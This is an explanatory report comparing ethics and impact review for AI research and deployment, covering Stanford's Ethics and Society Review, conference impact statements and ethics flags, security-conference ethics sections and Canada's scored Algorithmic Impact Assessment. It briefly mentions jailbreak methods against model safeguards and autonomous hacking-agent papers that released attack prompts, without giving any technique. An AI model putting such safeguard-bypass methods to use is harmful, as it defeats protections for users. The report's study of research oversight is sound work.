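These figures measure which risks applicants and panellists thought to mention. Bias may well be the most common risk in AI research, but researchers have also learned to look for it. The ESR's instructions include a list of common risks taken from its earlier reviews, and applicants who read the list will tend to write about what is on it. A risk that nobody named in the first few years could therefore stay off the list for a long time.

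The list does seem to help, though. The nanoscience applicants in Owen and Goldberg's experiment, which Prunkl and colleagues describe, had no guidance on methods and mostly listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. A Stanford team was planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. By working through the ESR's examples, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool, and the panel pressed them for stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a single case that the ESR's own staff chose to report, but it shows a specific change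 in what the researchers did, which a survey percentage can't.

The submission also advises assessing a technology in the setting where people will use it. A tool that diagnoses cancer raises different questions in a laboratory than in a health system where an insurer might use its output to refuse a claim. This advice is harder to follow for a general-purpose model, which people use in thousands of settings, most of them unknown to the developer at release.

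Follow-up is still the weakest part. HAI's 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the required contents do not include whether researchers kept the commitments in their ESR statements. The 2024 submission reports the frequency of risks and describes several cases, but it does not repeat the first-year survey or count how many commitments were completed. HAI could fix much of this by adding one question about those commitments to the final report.

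### What it costs, and who has copied it

Stanford HAI acknowledges that the review takes extra time and expertise, but gives no figure for either. Magnus thinks the biggest challenge is scale, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. If two panellists each spent three hours on a proposal, 40 proposals would take 240 hours, which a university can get from willing professors. Four thousand would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 people working full time for a year, and a funder would have to hire them.

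The proposals reviewed by 2024 averaged roughly $400,000 each, so six hours of a professor's time would be a tiny part of each budget. Paying reviewers is probably less difficult than finding people who know enough about both the technology and its social setting, and who want to review proposals instead of doing their own research. Margaret Levi, another founder, said in 2021 that the team was looking for ways to avoid demanding too much of the faculty.

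The European Union has handled large numbers of proposals by sorting them. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics procedure that Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe, applied to every proposal in line for funding. All applicants filled in a checklist, and those who declared an ethical issue had to add an annex. In one branch of the programme, internal staff first set aside the proposals that raised no immediate concern. At least two outside experts screened the others, and only serious or complex cases went on to a full assessment. Sorting saves a lot of work, but it depends on someone spotting the problem early, and the toxicity algorithm could easily have looked harmless on a checklist.

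Stanford HAI recommended that NSF take a cheaper approach by adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels and asking every applicant about possible harm under Broader Impacts. Reviewers would judge the potential for harm, whether the project had a way to detect it, and whether the team was qualified to deal with it. This would fill the main gap in the Broader Impacts criterion.

Evidence of adoption elsewhere is thin. Stanford University (2023) claimed that other programmes and schools on campus were exploring the ESR and that several major technology companies were using it as a model, but the university was promoting its own work and named no company. *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), published by CASBS, the Stanford centre that ran the review, credits the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with supporting the ESR's expansion. The Stanford Daily reports that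 researchers have asked the board for reviews that no funder required, which is a good sign because they had nothing to gain except the advice.

### Government gates on research

A reviewer who coaches researchers, without the power to reject their projects, is probably right for a $75,000 seed grant. Some research is dangerous enough to need a reviewer with that power, and the United States and China have both written rules that provide for one.

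The US rules cover dual-use research in the life sciences, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could use to cause serious harm. A White House policy issued in May 2024 applied to federally funded experiments with certain dangerous agents and toxins, and to work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Researchers had to identify projects that might qualify, and a review body at their institution had to check their judgement. Work on a qualifying project could not begin until the funding agency had approved a plan for managing the risks. Projects in the most dangerous category also needed a review at the federal department level.

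This requirement is much stricter than Stanford's, partly because it applies to a much narrower range of research. A reviewer can compare a proposed experiment with a list of agents and a list of worrying outcomes, such as making a virus spread more easily. Nobody has a comparable list for damage to public debate or the labour market, so a review of those effects would have to rely far more on judgement.

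The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful, until the new policy was ready. Violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House missed its early September 2025 deadline. The government therefore had tougher penalties in place before it had settled the procedure, which can make it hard for a laboratory to work out whether the rules cover its experiment.

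Both versions work mainly through federal funding, whereas China's rules apply to the research itself and so also cover companies that fund their own. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures, which have been in force since 1 December of that year. They require organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical matters. A committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation and experts in ethics and law. It reviews a project before work starts and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. It must also check on approved projects, generally at least once a year.

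Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness, and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. A reviewer can hold up the work because of these societal effects, which neither NSF nor Stanford's panel can do on its own authority.

Whether this power does good depends on the purpose it is used for. A system that can mobilise public opinion might spread lies before an election, or it might help citizens organise against a corrupt official. A government that fears the second use can block it under the same rule. The first committee also usually belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, so outside members would need some courage to hold up an important product. How often these committees refuse projects would be a better guide to their strength than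 the wording of the measures.

In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released draft measures specifically on AI ethics for public comment. The measures would allow an organisation to have a specialised outside centre do its ethics review. That could help small companies that have no ethics specialists, and an outside centre might be more independent than a committee of colleagues, provided it doesn't depend on repeat business from the companies it reviews.

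The Chinese trigger is more relevant to a frontier AI company, because such a company can train a model without applying for a grant. It could still use Stanford's method internally, with computing time in place of grant money, by withholding the allocation for a large training run until the team had answered a panel's questions. The people planning the model would then have to think about its effects while they could still change it.

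### Asking safety researchers about harm

Research meant to make AI safer can also cause harm. A reliable method for getting past a model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but an attacker can use it too. The toxicity algorithm had the same problem, since a tool that helps chemists avoid poisons can also help someone find them. Funders of AI safety research therefore have good reason to ask applicants how their results could cause harm, and applicants shouldn't be exempt because their purpose is worthy.

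HAI requires all seed grant applicants to write the same page on risks. This includes applicants whose work falls under "studying and shaping the societal impact of AI," one of the priority areas in the 2026 call.

HAI does not use this procedure for all its grants, however. Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, with a deadline of 1 May 2026, offers up to $100,000 for projects such as using AI to monitor terrorist threats or illicit nuclear activities. Much of its subject matter is at least as sensitive as that of an ordinary seed grant, though it isn't an AI safety programme in the narrow sense. The application includes an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs, and the call does not mention the ESR.

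The statement must cover the ethical dilemmas that the project seeks to address, along with "the potential ethical implications that could follow from your work". A safety researcher would find the dilemmas easy to describe, because the dangers she hopes to prevent are the reason she applied. She could write two paragraphs about how terrorists might use AI but only a vague sentence about how they might use her paper. The ESR's format makes that harder, because she must name a risk her own project creates and say how she will change the design to reduce it.

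## Impact statements and ethics flags at AI conferences

AI researchers who never apply for a grant still have to publish, and the most prestigious venues in their field are conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required all authors to write about the societal impact of their papers. It dropped the rule a year later, and other conferences have since tried stricter and looser ones. Together, these rules are the largest natural experiment so far in making AI researchers write about impact. Thousands of authors had to respond, and the responses in accepted papers are public.

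A conference has less power over research than a funder does. By the time authors submit a paper, they have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. The conference can reject the paper, but the authors can then submit it elsewhere.

### The 2020 statements

The NeurIPS rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions, as Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) report in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. Authors had to discuss possible societal consequences, good and bad, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. If their work was so theoretical or general that they foresaw no particular application, they could write that the section was not applicable. Reviewers could also put an ethics flag on a paper that raised an ethical concern, sending it to a separate team of ethics reviewers.

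A poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but it is less clear whether unethical research could. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, but the call for papers, quoted in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), had a line suggesting that it could. An author who read the rules could reasonably conclude that a statement was required but that its quality hardly mattered.

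*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 percent of papers opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theory papers therefore discussed impact, although NeurIPS had told authors that very theoretical work could skip the statement.

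The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Of all the 2020 statements, it is probably the closest to what the manager with the blank page has to write. But OpenAI had several people working on the analysis, all named in the paper's list of contributions, and for some of them it was their main work on the paper.

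Most authors put in much less effort. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Sixteen percent sought outside support. Some authors who supported the requirement found thinking the matter through the most valuable part, as people who favour impact statements for the sake of reflection would hope.

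Ashurst and colleagues also found synonyms of "positive" in 90 percent of the statements and synonyms of "negative" in 80 percent. They call this word count a crude proxy, and it doesn't separate serious admissions from passing remarks. Still, it suggests that asking for both kinds of consequence got most authors to at least mention harm, which is more than the nanoscience applicants did when a funder asked them about future societal risks.

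In the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, the most common concerns were bias (24 percent), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent). Only 6 percent discussed labour. Bias came up far more often in Stanford's ethics review, which gives applicants a list of common risks. NeurIPS gave very little official guidance, and authors interpreted the task in very different ways. Some wrote only about effects on their technical field, and others considered only immediate impacts, such as those within the next six months.

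### When the statement became optional

For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact section with a checklist after surveying authors and talking to researchers. The checklist included the question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" NeurIPS encouraged this discussion but did not reject papers for leaving it out. The discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page to make up for this and other new requirements, but they could use it for anything.

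Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 (33 percent) of the papers from 2021. Their software searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so it may have missed some discussions. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found none. With so small a sample, about one in five of those 1,566 papers could still contain a discussion, which would raise the overall share to just under half. Even then, many fewer authors wrote about impact once it was optional.

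The same thing shows up in AI research on music. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared ISMIR, a music information retrieval conference that offers authors an optional extra page for ethics, with NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces that requires an ethics statement.

| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|
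| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, but authors could declare it not applicable | 90% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | Required | 98% of the AI papers |

The NIME figure is less impressive than it looks because many of the statements were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went beyond matters such as funding and how the researchers had recruited participants. But the authors were mostly answering the questions in the guidelines, which covered funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, with only a general invitation to add anything else that "helps ethically situate your research". ISMIR's optional rule produced fewer statements, but a larger share of them (29 of 37) discussed possible harms.

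The 2021 NeurIPS statements were not very deep either. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, but 36 percent of the statements also discussed positive ones, and some discussed only those. Eleven percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, but only five papers, about 2 percent, had implemented one.

Authors often attributed the danger to something other than their own work. Fourteen percent blamed malicious users, and 18 percent warned that people might apply the method where it wasn't meant to work. Others left the problem to practitioners or future research. One team noted that someone could use its algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities, then wrote that it "should be ensured" that nobody used it harmfully, without saying who would ensure this.

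Some authors argued that their paper carried only the risks of its whole subfield. The argument has some merit, since one more clustering method probably adds almost nothing to the dangers of clustering. But if every author can make it, no one is ever responsible for the effects of the field as a whole. The Supreme Court's railway decision left a similar gap in environmental review.

Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted the subfield argument as a reason not to reject a paper. From 2021, NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, and about 265 papers had ethics reviews that year. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. These outcomes are consistent with the programme chairs' earlier description of the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

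Two thirds of the 96 public ethics reviews recommended adding material to the paper, 27 percent recommended steps towards reducing harm, and 6 percent recommended removing material. A few requests affected the research itself. One reviewer objected to an ethically questionable image dataset, and the authors promised to replace it, explaining that they had chosen it only because an earlier paper had used it. NeurIPS did not check whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations unless it had made acceptance conditional on them.

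### ICML's stock sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later introduced its own compulsory statement. Jessica Hullman (2024), who co-wrote the NeurIPS studies by Nanayakkara et al. and Liu et al., quotes the rule in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. Authors must include a separate section, which does not count towards the page limit, on the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences. ICML's 2026 author instructions still list impact statements among the conference's policies.

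Authors who think they have little to say can use ICML's ready-made statement that the paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns authors to think before using it, because the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many authors use the stock sentence, although the accepted papers are public and a simple text search would find most cases. The total would be hard to interpret, since a theorist who sees no particular consequences uses the sentence honestly. The rate at which reviewers flag papers containing it would be more useful, because it would show how often a reviewer sees a concern that the author didn't think worth mentioning.

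ICML's 2025 guidance also told authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. They can't honestly answer with the stock sentence. The requirement seems worthwhile because authors don't reliably raise the issue themselves. Barnett and colleagues examined 25 prominent AI music papers from the 2020s, most with at least one industry author, and found that only two discussed possible copyright infringement. At ISMIR, 13 of the 29 statements about harm discussed it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of the subject, which is plausible, though the two groups of papers also differ in other ways.

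Hullman suggests requiring authors to discuss impact in their review of related work, citing existing critical research. Machine learning researchers know how to find and cite papers, but most have no training in predicting social effects. The critics they cite also have less reason than the authors to play down the harm. One commenter on her post objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find just before the deadline, and that the same few papers would collect citations regardless of quality. A sceptic might add that they would expect this in many cases, since it already happens with ordinary citations.

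The same commenter proposed exempting a random half of papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether their effects on society differed from those of the other half. Those effects would be very hard to measure for a typical paper. A conference could more easily compare what the two groups of authors did, such as whether they restricted access to a risky dataset.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

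The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can follow papers after reviewers flag them. Nishi and colleagues used these records to test whether ethics flags change research or only how authors write about it.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched a catalogue of scholarly works for later versions, using titles, authors' surnames and key terms. They then read the 601 best matches and kept 446 that were clearly the same project.

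For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change as procedural if it affected matters such as consent, access to data or oversight, and as methodological if it affected the data, models, evaluations or experimental design. They classed a new paragraph on limitations as "mainly rhetorical".

| What changed in relation to the flag | Papers | Share |
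|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors changed their procedures or methods for 76 papers (17 percent). Some removed information that identified people, and others added safety evaluations or obtained consent. For the other 370 papers, authors did not change the research to address the flagged concern.

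The sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 17 percent figure is only three or four points. The coding is a bigger source of uncertainty. Four researchers did it by hand and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they didn't report how often they agreed, and it can't always have been obvious whether a change was rhetorical or procedural.

The study also misses every project that authors abandoned because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They could not trace 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Many of those authors probably gave up for other reasons, or changed the paper too much for the search to find it. But if flags had ended even one in ten of these projects, that would be about 140, nearly twice the 76 that changed. The study also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers could still hold them to their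 promises.

However, some of the 76 papers might have changed anyway. Authors usually keep working on a paper after a rejection, and a team may add a safety evaluation because a co-author suggested it. A comparison with rejected papers that had no ethics flag would help, for instance by showing how often authors add safety evaluations without being flagged.

A flag can also be wrong, so the 83 percent is not a failure rate. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In six of the 25, the researchers already followed the practice in question. Some of the 153 authors who mainly changed the wording may also have done what the reviewer wanted, since the NeurIPS ethics reviewers in 2021 mostly asked for more discussion. The study would be much stronger if independent experts had judged which flags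 deserved a change in the research.

One pattern in the review histories is hard to excuse. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but the later versions did not include them, as one would expect if the authors were responding more to the score than to the concern. In at least one case, though, the reviewer who raised the ethical issue scored the paper higher than the other reviewers did. Its authors had good reason to think that the technical objections were preventing publication, and to spend their time on those.

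Nishi and colleagues invited authors from the 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as mostly similar, with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract and compared review to a "coin flip". The third called review "an editorial process", but had cut part of the work and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, which sounds like a substantial change to the research. Three interviews can illustrate how an author may think about flags, but they can't show how common these attitudes are.

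Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, without revealing the previous review to the paper's ordinary reviewers or to the area chairs who oversee them. This would take little work, and it would remove the advantage of resubmitting to new reviewers who might miss the problem. Authors would have to disclose mistaken flags too, but they could dispute them. The scheme relies on authors' honesty, although at ICLR anyone can check the public record.

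They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper, while researchers can still change how they collect data. Stanford does something similar with grant proposals. It would be much harder for a conference, which would have to review thousands of plans, including many that would never become papers.

### Conferences that reject papers without an ethics section

Computer security researchers attack systems to learn how to protect them, so their methods can hurt people before anyone applies the results. In one notorious case, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately vulnerable code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its developers' consent. IEEE S&P, one of the field's four leading conferences, accepted their paper on the experiment in 2021. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of the field for *Reflection, Education,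 Consistency*, and nine mentioned this case when explaining why conferences had become stricter.

USENIX Security, another of the four, made an ethics section compulsory for every paper in 2025. The rule surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20 percent of papers in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. Authors are unlikely to overlook the requirement again. NeurIPS did nothing comparable in 2020.

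*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined the 2026 ethics requirements of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject papers that do not meet their requirements, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require a titled ethics section in every paper. (Hantke and colleagues list only USENIX Security as having introduced one so far.) USENIX Security also requires authors to identify who the work could affect, weigh benefits against harms, explain their decision to go ahead, and either describe mitigations or list the remaining risks. This is much closer to an impact assessment than anything NeurIPS or ICML asks for.

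More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought more about ethics when writing a paper for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A conference chair reported that almost everyone hated the rule, mainly because USENIX Security had enforced it so strictly. People who agree to an interview about research ethics probably care more about the subject than most, so the positive answers may somewhat overstate how much the sections help.

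There is still a good argument for making everyone write the section. One interviewee pointed out that the worst ethical problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work, and those authors would skip a voluntary section. Requiring it at least makes them consider whether ethics applies, and gives reviewers a short text to compare with the methods.

Ethics committees at these conferences examine papers that reviewers have flagged and question the authors, but they can only recommend rejection, and the programme chairs decide. They also see the work after the researchers have done it. One conference offered ethics advice before submission but stopped because few people used it. Rejection does not always prevent publication either. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Nishi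 and colleagues want to close the same gap at AI conferences.

Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. Fifty-seven percent mentioned that someone could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported a concrete measure to prevent it. By contrast, 91 percent described controls that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules, so they provide a baseline for checking later whether stricter requirements reduced the gap.

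### Two proposals to widen the duty

The impact statements at NeurIPS mostly covered familiar problems such as bias and privacy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that authors also attach a completed sheet of questions about existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In one part, authors explain how their work could reduce such risks from advanced AI and whether the approach depends on fragile results or reliable human supervision. In the other, they state whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe a way in which it could hasten the dangers.

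The second part is more useful because it concerns something authors can test. Suppose a team has a method for making a language model more truthful. If the method also makes the model much better at planning and reasoning, the team may have made AI more powerful and only slightly safer. Readers can check the team's answer against its results on standard benchmarks, which they can't do with a general remark about the future of society.

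The sheet would suit some papers much better than others. For a proof about clustering, most honest answers would be that the work has no foreseeable effect on human extinction, and ten such answers would be no more useful than one stock sentence. A conference could avoid most of these uninformative answers by requiring the sheet only when researchers claim their work improves the safety or general capabilities of large models. Someone else would still have to read the answers critically, because the people writing them want their paper accepted.

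Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) made a different proposal in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*. They argue that responsible-AI research, which tries to make AI fairer, safer or more accountable, can have unintended harmful consequences like any other research. For example, a team checking whether a hiring system discriminates may need to collect data on applicants' race or disability, which someone could later leak or misuse. A filter for abusive language may silence people who write in a dialect it handles badly.

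These researchers may be easier to persuade than most. At NeurIPS in 2020, authors working on the social aspects of machine learning opted out least often and wrote the longest statements of any subject area, averaging 211 words. All 54 of the papers on AI agents that break into computers named someone who would benefit, and 72 percent mentioned the shortage of security testers or making security available to more people. Yet half released their code or attack prompts, which an attacker could use as easily as a tester.

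## Scored impact assessments before an AI system is put into use

A government office that is about to let software sort benefit claims can name the decision, the claimants and the officers who will read the output. A reviewer can therefore ask it much more detailed questions than they could ask a researcher who has published a clustering method and may not know who will use it. Canada's government asks departments 106 such questions and converts the answers into a score, which determines what a department has to do before it switches the system on.

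### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages Canada's federal administration, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems used in administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is covered even if it only produces a summary that an officer reads before deciding. The directive also covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not one that points the public to government websites. Research prototypes and national security systems are exempt.

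A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase. It completes the questionnaire again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built, and publishes that second version. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Government of Canada's current page for the questionnaire, gives the number of questions in each part and the points they carry. The last column of the table below shows invented scores for software that estimates how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent.

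| Part | Questions | Maximum points | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

A system's raw impact score is reduced by 15 percent if the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77. Below that threshold, the score is not reduced at all. The fraud detector has 61 points, so its score stays at 95, or 56 percent of the maximum.

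That percentage puts the system in one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) up to 50, Level III (high) up to 75, and Level IV (very high) covers the rest. The fraud detector is at Level III.

If the department improves its audit trail and earns one more mitigation point, the score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48 percent, and the system drops to Level II.

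The level matters because it determines the department's duties. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025, and these are some of the main duties in a draft of that revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of expert reviewers | None | One | One | Two |
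| Who can make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
| What people learn after a refusal | How the system works in general | Reasons for their own case | Reasons for their own case | Reasons for their own case |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

If the system earns 61 mitigation points, a human must decide whether to investigate each claimant, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. If it earns 62, the software can open investigations itself, as long as staff can override it, and a less senior official can approve the launch. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same rules on expert review and human decisions, but it didn't require approval for systems at the two lower impact levels.

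### Problems with the score

The reduction is reasonable in that it gives a project team a reason to add safeguards while the system is still easy to change. But any safeguards worth enough points will earn it, whether or not they address the system's main danger. The final score also stays the same if a team far below 62 points does even less, or if a team that has reached 62 does more. The reduction does have a limit, since a system with a raw score above about 150 stays at Level IV however many safeguards it has.

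The fraud detector could also reach Level II through its risk answers. It would have to lose 11 points. The data questions are worth 3.4 points each on average, so changing three or four of those answers might be enough. The department could change them honestly, for example by no longer giving the software personal information it doesn't need.

A team could also get a lower score by knowing less. The instructions tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm shouldn't count. But on risk questions, a team that never checked the quality of its data can get a lower score than a team that checked and found problems. The government can ask for supporting documents, and the second assessment should replace some of the unknowns with answers. Still, a more cautious rule would give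 an unknown risk the highest score until someone found out the answer.

Adding up the points can also understate a serious harm. The impact part covers rights, health, economic interests and whether people can reverse the decision, yet it carries fewer points than the data part. A system with full marks on impact and no other risk points would score 52 out of 169, or 31 percent, and count as moderate. No real system would get zero on everything else, but a department's low scores on data and project management can still offset a high score on impact. One remedy, similar to Horizon Europe's thresholds, would be to put any system that could do severe and irreversible harm at Level III or above, whatever its total.

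The Treasury Board team that maintains the questionnaire has called it a work in progress, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The team has kept changing the questionnaire, most recently adding more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts alongside the 2025 revision of the directive.

### How many departments comply

Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported that departments had submitted only one assessment by February 2021, almost a year after compliance became compulsory. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024. Even if each of the 22 came from a different institution, about 75 of the 97 institutions in scope had published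 none, though some of these institutions probably had no system that needed one.

Calculating a compliance rate from these counts requires knowing how many systems the directive covers. Studies of New York City's law on auditing hiring software have run into the same problem. The Canadian government did not have a complete list of its AI in 2025, according to a Treasury Board official quoted in a Canadian Press story carried by Global News (2025). That November it published its first register of AI systems, which lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5 percent, but that is not a reliable compliance rate, because the systems in the register may not be the same as those the directive covers.

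That figure would be nearly meaningless. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register includes systems that departments are only exploring or developing. It also includes tools unrelated to administrative decisions and omits automated systems that don't use AI, some of which fall under the directive. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that departments use 86 percent of the registered systems internally. Excluding internal systems wouldn't solve the problem, because a tool that only officers see may still influence whether someone gets a benefit.

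Readers could easily answer the question from the register if each entry showed whether the directive applied and linked to the assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa suggests adding such links. She notes that departments are supposed to put their assessments on the government's open data portal, "and some are" there. Das and colleagues complain more broadly that the entries describe the technology but include little about the staff who use it, the training they need or how they handle uncertain results. If an office refuses someone's claim, that person could learn from the register that the office uses AI and still not know what to challenge.

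There is less evidence about the quality of individual assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges the policy team identified during a 2022 review. People the team consulted also thought departments were inconsistent in how they updated assessments and whom they consulted while writing them, according to the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. These findings about process don't show whether departments gave accurate answers. Internal reviewers also warned in an unpublished report that the rules are too narrow and could damage public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*.

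The government responded to several of these complaints. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment before the system goes into use, and in January 2025 the Treasury Board Secretariat released a guide to make peer reviews more consistent. The 2024 draft revision also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software, and to use these records to correct problems. This is better follow-up than Stanford's ethics review or the AI conferences have, because it collects evidence about what happened to people, but it will be of little use for systems whose departments never complied.

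The published assessments let an outsider see how a department reached its impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an employment insurance system with a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 on an older version of the questionnaire. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score, but the system was at Level I anyway, so it needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. A reader who thinks 30 is too low can point to the answers that look wrong.

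### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment is not scored.

The European Commission's *Article 27* covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do the assessment. Banks that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health cover must do it too. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to, although hiring is also on the high-risk list.

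The deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The list's main strength is that an assessor can't answer most of its questions from the developer's technical documents. Software that is fairly harmless in an office where a caseworker reads every file may be dangerous in one where she has ninety seconds per file and a target to meet.

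After the assessment, the deployer must notify the national regulator of the results but doesn't have to wait for approval. The Act therefore has no equivalent of sending a Level IV system to the Treasury Board. Member states may be able to add one. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard and leaves national authorities free to demand more rigorous scrutiny before public bodies use a system.

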